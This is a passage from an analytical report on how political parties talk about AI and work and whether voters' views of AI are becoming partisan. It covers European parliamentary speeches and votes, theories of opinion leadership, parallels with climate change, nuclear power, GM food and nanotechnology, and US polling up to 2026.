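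Most party families support training to a similar degree, probably because it suits almost any view of AI. A conservative can present it as a way for companies to adopt AI faster, and a social democrat as protection for people whose jobs are disappearing.

### Why the left is divided

Most social democrats take a side on AI, even though as a group they fall in the middle. Some of their speeches present AI as a threat and generally call for regulation, but these are outweighed by speeches that present it as an opportunity and mostly call for investment. A 2025 Labour speech in Britain combined the two views, acknowledging that AI would displace workers and offering free training.

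Chueri and Törnberg attribute the split on the left to the voters each party represents. Social democrats have many secure, middle-class voters as well as workers at risk, so they have reason to promise both modernisation and protection. The radical left is closer to insecure workers and more used to open conflict with employers. Green voters are united more by a wish for democratic and environmental control over technology than by job insecurity, and some greens welcome AI where it serves environmental goals. These explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested with the speeches, which don't show which voters each speaker had in mind.

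Part of the split may also come from holding office, since social democrats lead governments far more often than the radical left does. The model behind these party-family estimates doesn't control for whether a party is in office.

The division on the left matters for the gap in public attitudes. If voters followed their parties closely, radical-left supporters would become much more worried about AI than conservatives, but social democratic voters might change their views only a little. Where social democrats are the largest party on the left, the average left-wing voter would hear a mixed message.

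### Why the radical right favours adoption

Workers exposed to automation have often supported radical right parties, which gives those parties an obvious reason to campaign against AI. They mostly don't do so in parliament, where they talk about competitiveness, national strength and the danger of falling behind, much as the mainstream right does.

Radical-right parties already have an explanation for economic insecurity that doesn't involve AI. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* attributes the link between AI exposure and radical-right support to people wrongly blaming migration and losing trust in politics. If that is right, a radical-right party can win these workers by opposing immigration and the political establishment, without mentioning AI. But people who distrust politicians might blame migrants for reasons unrelated to their jobs, which weakens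 the evidence for this explanation.

The usual ways of restricting AI at work are also a poor fit for the radical right. Giving unions a say over software, for example, would strengthen organisations that often oppose the radical right. But AI investment fits easily with a promise to make the nation strong and independent of foreign technology.

A radical-right party could still turn against AI and appeal to worried voters it already attracts. It would have to change its rhetoric more than its electorate. Chueri and Törnberg found no sign of such a turn by April 2026.

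### A vote on one word

A party whose speeches are mainly about investment may still vote for strict rules. On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament voted on a non-binding resolution about AI and algorithmic management at work. Among other things, it said that no algorithm alone should decide whom to hire. Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wrote the resolution.

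Political groups broadly agreed at first. In July 2025, all the groups on the European Parliament's employment committee supported a draft regulatory framework, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. The committee later voted 41 to 6, with 4 abstentions, to request a new law, according to the Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*.

Before the full Parliament voted, the EPP and the radical-right Patriots for Europe asked for a separate vote on the word "legislative" in the request to the European Commission for a "legislative proposal" (European Parliament, *Results of votes*, 2025). MEPs approved the request for a proposal by 525 votes to 55, then removed the word "legislative" by 368 to 279. The table compares the vote on that word, counted from the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2025), with the final vote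 on the resolution, taken from HowTheyVote.eu's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Political group | Keeping "legislative" | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 39 / 0 / 1 | 41 / 0 / 0 |
| Greens | 48 / 0 / 0 | 48 / 0 / 0 |
| Social democrats (S&D) | 126 / 0 / 0 | 125 / 0 / 0 |
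| Liberals (Renew) | 41 / 25 / 2 | 52 / 10 / 5 |
| Centre right (EPP) | 7 / 166 / 0 | 160 / 9 / 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 1 / 73 / 0 | 4 / 11 / 58 |
| Patriots for Europe | 1 / 77 / 0 | 1 / 9 / 67 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 / 21 / 1 | 1 / 3 / 20 |

Every social democrat who voted wanted to keep the word, compared with 4% of the EPP. Even Buła voted to remove it. On the same day, 95% of the EPP supported the resolution as a whole, so the gap between the two groups was 96 points on the word and 5 points on the full text. Both groups agreed that AI at work needed some response, but they disagreed over whether to ask for a binding law.

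The left was more united in the vote than in the speeches. Social democrats in national parliaments lean towards enablement, but their MEPs voted unanimously for legislation. A party can hold both positions, subsidising AI while limiting how employers use it. And because the vote concerned how managers treat staff, social democrats could side with workers without opposing AI itself.

Most of the radical right abstained on the resolution as a whole rather than voting against it. In the ECR, which includes both radical-right and more mainstream conservative parties, 54 of the 73 members who voted on whether to ask for some kind of proposal were in favour. So the right seems more opposed to new law than to protecting workers from software.

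MEPs usually vote with their group, so their votes overstate how much the members of each group agree. Even so, the parties are much further apart over binding rules than left-wing and right-wing voters in Britain, who hardly differ in their views on laws for AI. Voters could move a long way apart if they began to follow their parties.

Bertuzzi expected the change of wording to do little to resolve the Commission's own division over binding rules (*EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, 2025). Agence Europe reported that the Commission's reply in March 2026 didn't commit it to a law. By late November its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped to adopt a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December (Aloisi and De Stefano, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, 2026).

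### What changes when a party takes office

Governing parties also tend to view AI more favourably. After controlling for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to discuss AI and work, to present AI as an opportunity, and to call for enablement. Opposition parties spoke more about threats and regulation. The two groups differed little on training. These differences were smaller than those between the radical left and other parties.

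Governments have good reasons to sound positive about AI. They are responsible for growth, buy AI for public services, and have national AI strategies to defend. They also have a record to point to, which König and Wenzelburger found makes it easier for a party to campaign on digital issues.

If being in office causes the difference, the gap between parties will change whenever power changes hands. Let D be the difference in points between how often left-wing and right-wing parties describe AI as a threat when neither has the advantage of office. Suppose that being in government lowers a party's share of threat speeches by g points. Then

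gap with the right in government = D + g

gap with the left in government = D − g.

With invented values of 40 for D and 5 for g, the gap is 45 points under a right-wing government and 35 under a left-wing one. A change of government moves the gap by 10 points even if neither side changes its ideology. On this reasoning, Labour's victory in Britain in July 2024 should have brought the main parties closer on AI, and a return of the right would push them apart. This effect would make the gap swing with elections but wouldn't make it grow over the long run.

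The study can't show that holding office makes parties keener on AI. The model for this comparison controls for party family but not for each individual party, so it partly compares different parties. Moderate social democrats, for example, may govern more often than more radical ones, and they would sound keener on AI even if they had never held office. Chueri and Törnberg also left out parties that support a government without joining it, and ministers whose party they couldn't identify.

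Whether a party is in government also complicates the comparison. Ministers announce and defend programmes, while opposition members look for faults, so a party that enters or leaves government may talk differently about AI without having changed its view. Voters would still hear the difference, so this is less of a problem for studying a party's influence on voters than for inferring what its politicians believe.

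A better test would compare the same party's speeches before and after it enters or leaves government. Britain would be a useful case because the speeches cover 18 months of Labour in opposition and nearly two years in power. If Labour became more positive and the Conservatives more negative after July 2024, a general rise or fall in optimism about AI couldn't explain both changes.

### More debate, but not clearly more disagreement

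Parliaments discuss AI much more than they did. Speeches picked out by the AI search terms rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives the share of all speeches that concerned AI and work:

2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%

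2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%.

The share tripled, but it was still only about one speech in 175.

The study doesn't show whether the parties also moved apart. Its model makes the same adjustment for every party family in a given year, so it can detect all parties becoming more worried, but not the radical left becoming more worried while conservatives became less so.

Comparing the model's predictions for different years wouldn't help either. Suppose 90% of radical-left speeches and 33% of conservative ones describe a threat, and a new year adds 0.5 to every party's log odds. The radical left rises to 94% and conservatives to 45%, so the gap shrinks from 57 points to 49. The model would predict this narrowing whether or not the parties had converged, because a party family already near 100% has little room to rise.

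A test for divergence would need a term for every combination of party family and year, so that each family could change at its own rate. There might be too few speeches to detect anything but a large shift. The seven families gave about 4,550 speeches, or roughly 160 per family per year. For shares near 50%, the margin of error on a change in the gap between two families would be about 15 percentage points, and larger in 2023, when there were fewer speeches.

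Other sources don't yet show whether the gap has widened. Hunter covers almost ten years of politicians' statements but reports the effect of ideology only for the period as a whole. Guglielmo's *Common Good or Good for Commodities?* describes a database of 38,356 passages about digital technology and AI from party manifestos. It could show whether parties' positions have diverged from one election to the next, but the analysis is still under way. A Commission proposal on algorithmic management would require MEPs to vote on binding rules again, and researchers could compare the result with the December 2025 vote.

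More debate could widen the gap among voters even if the parties stay as far apart as they were in 2023, because more people would hear about a disagreement that the parties rarely voiced then.

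## How party positions reach voters, and what earlier technologies show

Hardly anyone watches parliamentary debates, so a disagreement between parties over AI divides their voters only after several stages. Party leaders take opposing positions, journalists report them, supporters who follow the news adopt their own side's view, and eventually AI becomes another issue that separates left from right. The process can stop at any stage, as it did with genetically modified food in the United States.

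### From leaders to attentive supporters

The best-known account of how leaders influence public opinion is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message can change someone's mind only if they receive it, meaning that they notice and understand it, and then accept it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept if received).

People who follow politics receive more party messages, but they also tend to know which party a message comes from, so they are better at rejecting those from the other side. In this invented example, a left-wing party warns that AI will destroy jobs, a claim nobody believed beforehand.

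| Listener | Receives the warning | Accepts it if received | Changes view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing, follows politics | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Right-wing, follows politics | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Left-wing, ignores politics | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Right-wing, ignores politics | 20% | 60% | 12% |

The warning creates a 48-point gap among people who follow politics and only a 4-point gap among those who don't. If the main right-wing party gave the same warning, its attentive supporters would hear it from leaders they trust. Both sides would become more worried, and the gap would stay small. Zaller calls this the mainstream effect.

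Supporters might also agree with their leaders because they chose leaders who already agreed with them. Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using panel surveys that recorded people's opinions before an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. If the issue had changed votes, people who already liked the idea should have shifted towards Bush. Lenz found little sign of this. Instead, people who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the view of the one they already preferred.

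*Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) notes that Lenz's book has critics, but other evidence supports its conclusion. *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders* uses six rounds of interviews with the same Danes in 2010–11, when the main centre-right parties made two major policy changes. Opinion divided along party lines about as much as it does in experiments on party cues. *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, by Broockman and Butler, reports field experiments in which American state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them. The letters moved those constituents towards the legislator's view.

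A party's position can also repel its opponents. Ma and Miles (2025) found that Americans were less supportive of a hypothetical trade deal if their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. Bischof and Wagner report in *Do Voters Polarize When Radical Parties Enter Parliament?* that voters on both sides moved towards the extremes after a radical-right party entered the Dutch parliament in 2002. A right-wing party that promotes AI could therefore widen the gap by making the left less supportive of AI, even if its own supporters ignore the message.

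Party cues matter less when people know what a policy would do. Research described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, whereas encouraging them to think harder did not. Most voters know little about the details of AI law, which should leave them fairly open to party cues.

### How an issue becomes a party issue

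A single campaign can move supporters for a few months without leaving a lasting divide. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson studied a lasting divide over race. In the 1950s, both American parties contained supporters and opponents of civil rights. In 1964, the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, which Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in that year's election, had voted against. Politicians divided first, followed by activists and then ordinary voters. The change among voters began with a visible jump in the mid-1960s and continued slowly for years, partly because new voters had only known the parties as opponents on race.

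Carmines and Stimson argue that this happens only when an issue is easy, meaning that people can react to it without studying it. Whether companies should replace workers with machines is an easy question, but whether an employer must consult staff before buying scheduling software is a hard one. The European Parliament has been voting on hard questions of this kind.

### The public as a thermostat

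The main rival account expects voters to push back against the government. Christopher Wlezien proposed it in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), which looked at American opinion on government spending. People have a preferred level of policy, P*, and compare it with the current level, P. Their demand for more is

R = P* − P.

Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10 and the current law is at 4. The average left-wing voter wants 8 and the average right-wing voter wants 5, so the left wants the law to be 4 points stricter and the right wants it 1 point stricter. A new government then loosens the law to 2. The left now wants it 6 points stricter and the right 3, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the law should be. The gap between them is still 3 points.

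Polls usually ask whether the government is doing too little. If nearly everyone on the left already thinks so, most of any increase has to come from the right, which can narrow the gap between them.

The thermostat applies only to questions that people answer by comparing their wishes with current policy, so it doesn't directly predict whether people expect AI to destroy jobs. The next table shows what each account predicts for regulation, starting with a right-wing government that promotes AI and loosens the rules.

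| Account | Over one election cycle | After a left-wing government takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Party cues | The gap widens, first among people who follow politics, if left-wing leaders object | The gap stays unless leaders change position, and narrows if left-wing ministers start promoting AI |
| Issue evolution | A jump if the parties split sharply, otherwise a change too small to detect | The gap lasts and keeps growing over later elections |
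| Thermostat | Both sides want more regulation, and the gap stays the same or shrinks | Both sides want less new regulation once the rules tighten |

These accounts can all be partly right. The public as a whole could want more regulation while left and right move apart. People may also trust a powerful technology more when their own party is in office, in which case the gap would swing with each change of government. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, raises this idea because Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024. That was after Donald Trump won the election but before the new government had changed any policy, so the thermostatic account does not easily explain the shift.

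### Climate change and nuclear power

Climate change is the clearest case of a scientific question that became a partisan one. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, from the American pollster Gallup, reports figures up to March 2026. For nuclear power, Pew Research Center reports the level of public support in 2025, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) gives Pew's figures for 2016. Pew Research Center (2026) covers a separate question about what the government should encourage.

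| View | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 to 2026 | 72% to 90% | 52% to 28% | 20 to 62 points |
| Worry a great deal about warming | 2009–16 average to average since 2017 | 49% to 69% | 15% to 11% | 34 to 58 points |
| Favour expanding nuclear power | 2016 to 2025 | 38% to 52% | 51% to 69% | 13 to 17 points |
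| Government should encourage nuclear power | 2022 to 2026 | 32% to 38% | 42% to 54% | 10 to 16 points |

In 2001, majorities of both parties thought that humans were causing global warming. The gap between the parties then grew by 42 points in 25 years, an average of about 7 points every four years. That is roughly the margin of error on a change in the gap between two surveys with 1,000 people in each party, so comparing only two surveys four years apart could easily have missed it. A study that found no significant widening on AI between 2022 and 2026 therefore wouldn't rule out a gap growing as fast as the one on global warming did.

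Republicans account for 24 points of the 42-point change in the gap between the parties on the cause of warming, but Democrats account for 20 of the 24 points on worry. The surveys are repeated cross-sections, so they can't show how much of the change came from conversion, sorting or generational replacement.

The order of events fits reasonably well with voters taking cues from their parties. As late as 2008, both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a national cap on emissions. As presidents, Obama and Joe Biden took strong steps against climate change, while Trump's administrations cast doubt on it and reversed those steps. But politicians also respond to their voters and donors, so we can't conclude from the figures that leaders caused the whole divide.

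A different question gives a slightly smaller gap. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed climate change to human activity in March 2026, a gap of 54 points. Pew also let people say there was no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016.

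The gap over climate policy has lasted through three changes of president. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the parties have been at least 51 points apart throughout the decade that Pew has asked how much the federal government should do about warming. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted it to do more. If opinion depended mainly on which party was in power, the gap should have shrunk sharply at some point. Support in both parties could still have risen and fallen modestly together as voters reacted against current policy (a thermostatic response).

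Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought the news underestimated the seriousness of global warming rose from 38% to 44%. Gallup suggests that Trump's change of policy may explain this. Republicans moved in the same direction. The share of them who thought the news exaggerated the problem fell from 78% to 71%, but only 6% worried a great deal about it, their lowest figure on record. Respondents were also comparing their views with news coverage rather than with policy, so less alarming coverage could have produced the same result.

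The parties have long differed over nuclear power, but not by much. Support has risen on both sides, as Zaller's mainstream effect would predict when leaders broadly agree, and both the Biden and Trump administrations backed new reactors. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats in every Pew survey since 2016. Whether the gap is growing depends on the question. It grew by four to six points on the two questions in the table, which could be due to chance. But it narrowed when Gallup asked whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. Democratic support rose 10 points between 2021 and 2026, to 42%, while Republican support only edged up, to 52%. Other polls have found gaps as large as 28 points, but nuclear power still divides Americans much less than oil, coal or wind.

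Opinion on nuclear power can also change quickly when a party changes its position after an accident. In 2011, after the disaster at Japan's Fukushima plant, Germany's centre-right government reversed its plans to keep reactors running for longer. Meyer and Schoen (2017), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, found that voters became more sceptical of nuclear power, especially those who supported the governing parties. Supporters of all parties heard about the accident, so the larger shift among government supporters suggests that they were following their leaders. But they had probably been keener on nuclear power to begin with, so they had more room to change.

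### Genetically modified food and nanotechnology

Genetically modified (GM) food worried many Americans without dividing the parties. In *The New Food Fights* (2016), Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. The parties were this close even though the science was publicly debated and the public was much more doubtful than scientists. In surveys from 2014, Pew found that 88% of scientists thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public.

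Neither party made opposition to GM food part of its identity. Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016 with votes from both parties, and Obama signed it. People can also be suspicious of GM food whatever their politics. Someone on the left may distrust the companies that sell the seeds, while someone on the right may dislike tampering with nature.

Researchers were able to study opinion on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, before most people had formed one. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 1,862 people in December 2006, when more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the technology. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy,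 and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.

The researchers wanted to know whether people would become more favourable to nanotechnology as they learned more, or interpret the same facts according to their values. They measured values on two scales. Individualists want people to look after themselves, while communitarians put more weight on the needs of the group. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, while egalitarians want to reduce them. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The table shows the difference between the groups' average ratings, which is positive if the first group was more favourable.

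| Groups compared | Definition only | With both paragraphs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists minus communitarians | −0.08 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Hierarchs minus egalitarians | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | −0.12 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Republicans minus Democrats | 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.12 (not significant) |

The average rating hardly changed, at 2.66 without the paragraphs and 2.65 with them, but individualists became more favourable and communitarians less favourable. Although no party was mentioned, there was also a small reversal between liberals and conservatives. Liberals were more favourable than conservatives without the paragraphs and less favourable with them.

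The effects are modest on a scale with a range of three points, and the evidence for them isn't very strong. Each cultural group in the informed sample had only about 175 people. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which test for change only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Even then, the change between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level.

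The same survey shows why it's risky to infer the effect of knowledge from the opinions of people who already have it. Among those who had heard at least something about nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the better-informed group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, which learning about nanotechnology could not have made seem safer. Their general outlook probably made them both relaxed about risk and curious about new science. Similarly, people who use AI and like it may have been inclined to do both from the start.

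In a second experiment, arguments about nanotechnology divided people even when the arguments had no named source, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) adds that people's reactions to experts depended more on the values they thought the experts held than on what the experts knew. A scientist who sounds like a political opponent can therefore affect people in the same way as a cue from the other party.

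But information doesn't always divide people. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) found that misinformation about a new vaccine made Americans think it was more harmful, by about the same amount in each party.

### Why only some technologies divide the parties

People's values can make a party divide more likely, but they don't seem to be enough to create one. Kahan and colleagues thought that nanotechnology could become divisive, as nuclear power had, though not inevitably. Almost twenty years later, it still isn't a party issue. The experiment found differences that politicians could have used, but no party leader built a campaign on them.

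Climate change touched on values that divide left and right, and party leaders took opposing sides on it. The usual remedies, such as taxes and limits on industry, were also part of an existing dispute over how far government should interfere with business, so Republicans who disliked the remedies had a reason to doubt the problem. Nuclear power fits that dispute less neatly, because it appeals both to people who want lower emissions and to people who want more domestic energy. Labelling GM food placed few demands on anyone, unlike taxes or limits on industry.

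Leaders can also make an issue less partisan. According to *Subconstituency Reactions to Elite Depolarization in the Netherlands* (2011), the leaders of the two largest Dutch parties moved much closer together in their positions on nuclear power and redistribution in the 1980s and 1990s. Immigration and cultural issues later replaced these as the main source of conflict.

Events probably affect the average level of worry more than the gap between the parties. Gallup found that in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before. These increases did not bring the parties together. A wave of layoffs caused by AI might likewise raise worry across parties, and widen the gap only if party leaders disagreed about what had caused the layoffs or what to do about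 them.

Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, and it's easy to find reasons for an outcome once it is known. Still, the cases suggest watching for lasting disagreement between the largest parties, especially over a remedy that left and right already dispute. AI resembles climate policy in that limits on how employers use software would restrict business. But in most parliaments, social democrats and conservatives both talk mainly about investing in AI, which is closer to the pattern for nuclear power.

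### Party labels and AI policy

The most direct way to measure party influence on AI opinion would be to describe the same AI policy to everyone and vary which party or leader supports it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this and reported the effect. Estimates of how far a party label would move opinion on AI therefore rely on evidence from other issues, such as trade and Danish welfare policy.

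The closest substitute is an experiment that describes parties as using AI rather than as sponsoring a policy. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke recruited 4,451 Americans in June 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), split about equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents. One group read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, another read the same about Republicans, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately.

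Democrats became more supportive of a halt after reading about the deception, whichever party was responsible. Their opinion of the guilty party didn't change significantly. If they had been defending their own side, news of Democratic deception should have had less effect on their view of AI. This suggests that people can judge what AI does without being swayed by party loyalty, at least when the behaviour is plainly wrong. Loyalty can have far more influence when the disagreement is over how much to regulate employers.

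Other experiments vary the message or the messenger but not the party. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulating AI, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Because neither is a party leader, the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to Trump.

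A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that campaigns for AI companies to be liable for harm, used well-known names. Respondents agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements also differed in content, which may explain the result.

Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment in which people think about either their economic or their cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy. The experiment was due to include 600 to 800 participants and finish in November 2026. Even with 800, it would reliably detect a difference in how the identity groups respond only if that difference was at least about half a standard deviation. That is more than three times the leftward shift that Haslberger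 and colleagues found after people used ChatGPT, so a null result would not rule out smaller differences.

A test of party labels would need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on a view that about half the public holds, researchers need roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people per group.

The survey would have to split left-wing and right-wing voters into three groups each, which would see the policy with no label, their own party's label or the other side's label. That would take about 9,400 people, which is large but feasible. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about AI, which did not name a real leader, on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

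Americans already see some difference between the parties on AI, though less than on older issues. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. Even so, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the survey's smallest, against 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

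Many of these respondents probably couldn't have described either politician's AI policy. They may have been saying which leader they liked, much as Europeans seem to judge the EU's ability to regulate AI by what they think of the EU. But people can follow a party cue without understanding the policy, as long as they know whose it is.

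## The American party gap from 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question about AI under Joe Biden and under Donald Trump, so the United States is the best place to see how a change of government affects opinion on AI. Under Biden, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. By June 2025, five months into Trump's second term, the two parties were equally worried, and Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans on several other questions. In the figures below, the party gap is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, so a positive number means that a larger share of Democrats are worried.

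### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report the share of Democrats who were more concerned in three years. They also report that 50% of Republicans were more concerned in 2025, down 9 points since 2023, which implies 59% in 2023. Tech Brew (2025) puts the gap between the parties at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. The 2023 gap was 13 points, so a Republican figure for 2021 based on Tech Brew's estimate could be a few points off.

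| Pew survey | President | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Biden | 31% | about 46% | about −15 | 37% |
| July–August 2023 | Biden | 46% | 59% | −13 | 52% |
| June 2025 | Trump | 51% | 50% | +1 | 50% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and about 13 among Republicans, so the gap hardly moved. Most of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the national figure rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer.

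After 2023 the national figure stayed between 50% and 52%, while Democrats became 5 points more concerned and Republicans 9 points less. If each survey included 2,000 supporters of each party, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 5 points after weighting, so a 14-point change is far too large to be chance.

Which party changed more depends on the starting date. Republicans account for 9 of the 14 points by which the party gap has shifted since 2023. Since 2021, however, Democratic concern has risen by 20 points and Republican concern by only about 4, so over that period the reversal appears to come from Democrats.

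The 2021 figures are also harder to compare with later ones because Pew changed the question. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Later surveys asked about AI without explanation. The national figure rose by only one point when the wording changed, so the new wording probably made little difference, although it could have hidden a real change in opinion. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between 2023 and 2025.

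Pew asked the question again in June 2026, when 52% of adults were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks that figure down by age but not by party. In a year, that share rose from 47% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The national total is compatible with almost any party gap. For example, if the parties are equal in size, both could be at 52%, or Democrats could be at 62% and Republicans at 42%.

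Since young Americans lean Democratic, their growing worry should push the parties apart, but only slightly. Suppose the four age groups in Pew's table, from youngest to oldest, make up 25%, 35%, 20% and 20% of Democrats and 15%, 30%, 30% and 25% of Republicans. If each person's worry had changed only as much as the average for their age group, the party gap would have grown by about 1.5 points between 2023 and 2025, and by about another point in the year to June 2026. Age therefore explains perhaps a tenth of the 14-point change.

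### Trust in government and in companies

The reversal was larger when Pew asked about the government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2024 survey with one from February 2026. The table shows these results alongside those for the Pew question on concern and a question from the polling firm YouGov, which compares liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans.

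| View | Years | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% | −13 to +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 to 2026 | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% | −16 to +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% | −1 to +12 |
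| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 to 2026 | 42% to 61% | 45% to 44% | −3 to +17 |

All four gaps moved in the same direction, by 13 to 29 points, but only two clearly widened. The gap over concern closed, and the gap over confidence in the government reversed and ended slightly smaller than it began.

Comparing the government with companies gives a rough idea of how much the gap depends on who governs, because control of the government changed between the two surveys while the companies were mostly the same. The gap moved by 29 points for the government and 13 for companies. If the 13 points reflect a general change in how the parties see AI, the remaining 16 are probably about Trump being in charge. This split is imperfect because several technology executives have appeared beside Trump, and people may now judge their companies by that association.

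Democrats had lost trust in the US to regulate AI within ten weeks of Trump taking office. In March 2025, 56% of Democrats distrusted the US to do so effectively, compared with 38% of Republicans, according to Anderson and Bishop. The new administration had had little time to build a record on AI, so many people were presumably judging the president. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI, by 54% to 33%. Americans, like the Europeans whom Poushter and colleagues surveyed, seem to judge a regulator largely by what they think of whoever runs it.

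### OpenAI, Anthropic and a quarrel with the president

People's views of AI companies have also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reports on its annual survey with The Harris Poll, which scores the reputations of the most visible brands in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. These gaps are in points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage-point gaps in Pew's surveys.

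The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) calls the change a "polarization flip", but Republicans already rated OpenAI slightly higher than Democrats did in 2024, so in OpenAI's case an existing gap grew.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a gap of only 1 point. If Republicans have warmed to AI and Democrats have cooled on it, this small gap is surprising, because the two companies sell similar products. The gap was probably small because Anthropic had fallen out with the administration. It refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute gave Republicans a reason to dislike an American AI company they might otherwise have liked,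 and gave Democrats a reason to view it more favorably than other AI companies.

That explanation is based on one company and one year. Anthropic first appeared in the rankings in 2026, so its party gap may have been small before the quarrel too. Anthropic is also much less familiar to the public. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT and 6% had used Claude. The people who know enough to rate Anthropic may be unusual in other ways.

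The Axios survey suggests that Democrats haven't turned against AI as a bloc. Over the previous year, 35% of them had become more positive about it, compared with 44% of Republicans. More Democrats (40%) than Republicans (32%) expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages. These gaps of eight or nine points are modest by American standards. The figures The Washington Times quotes don't support its conclusion that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies.

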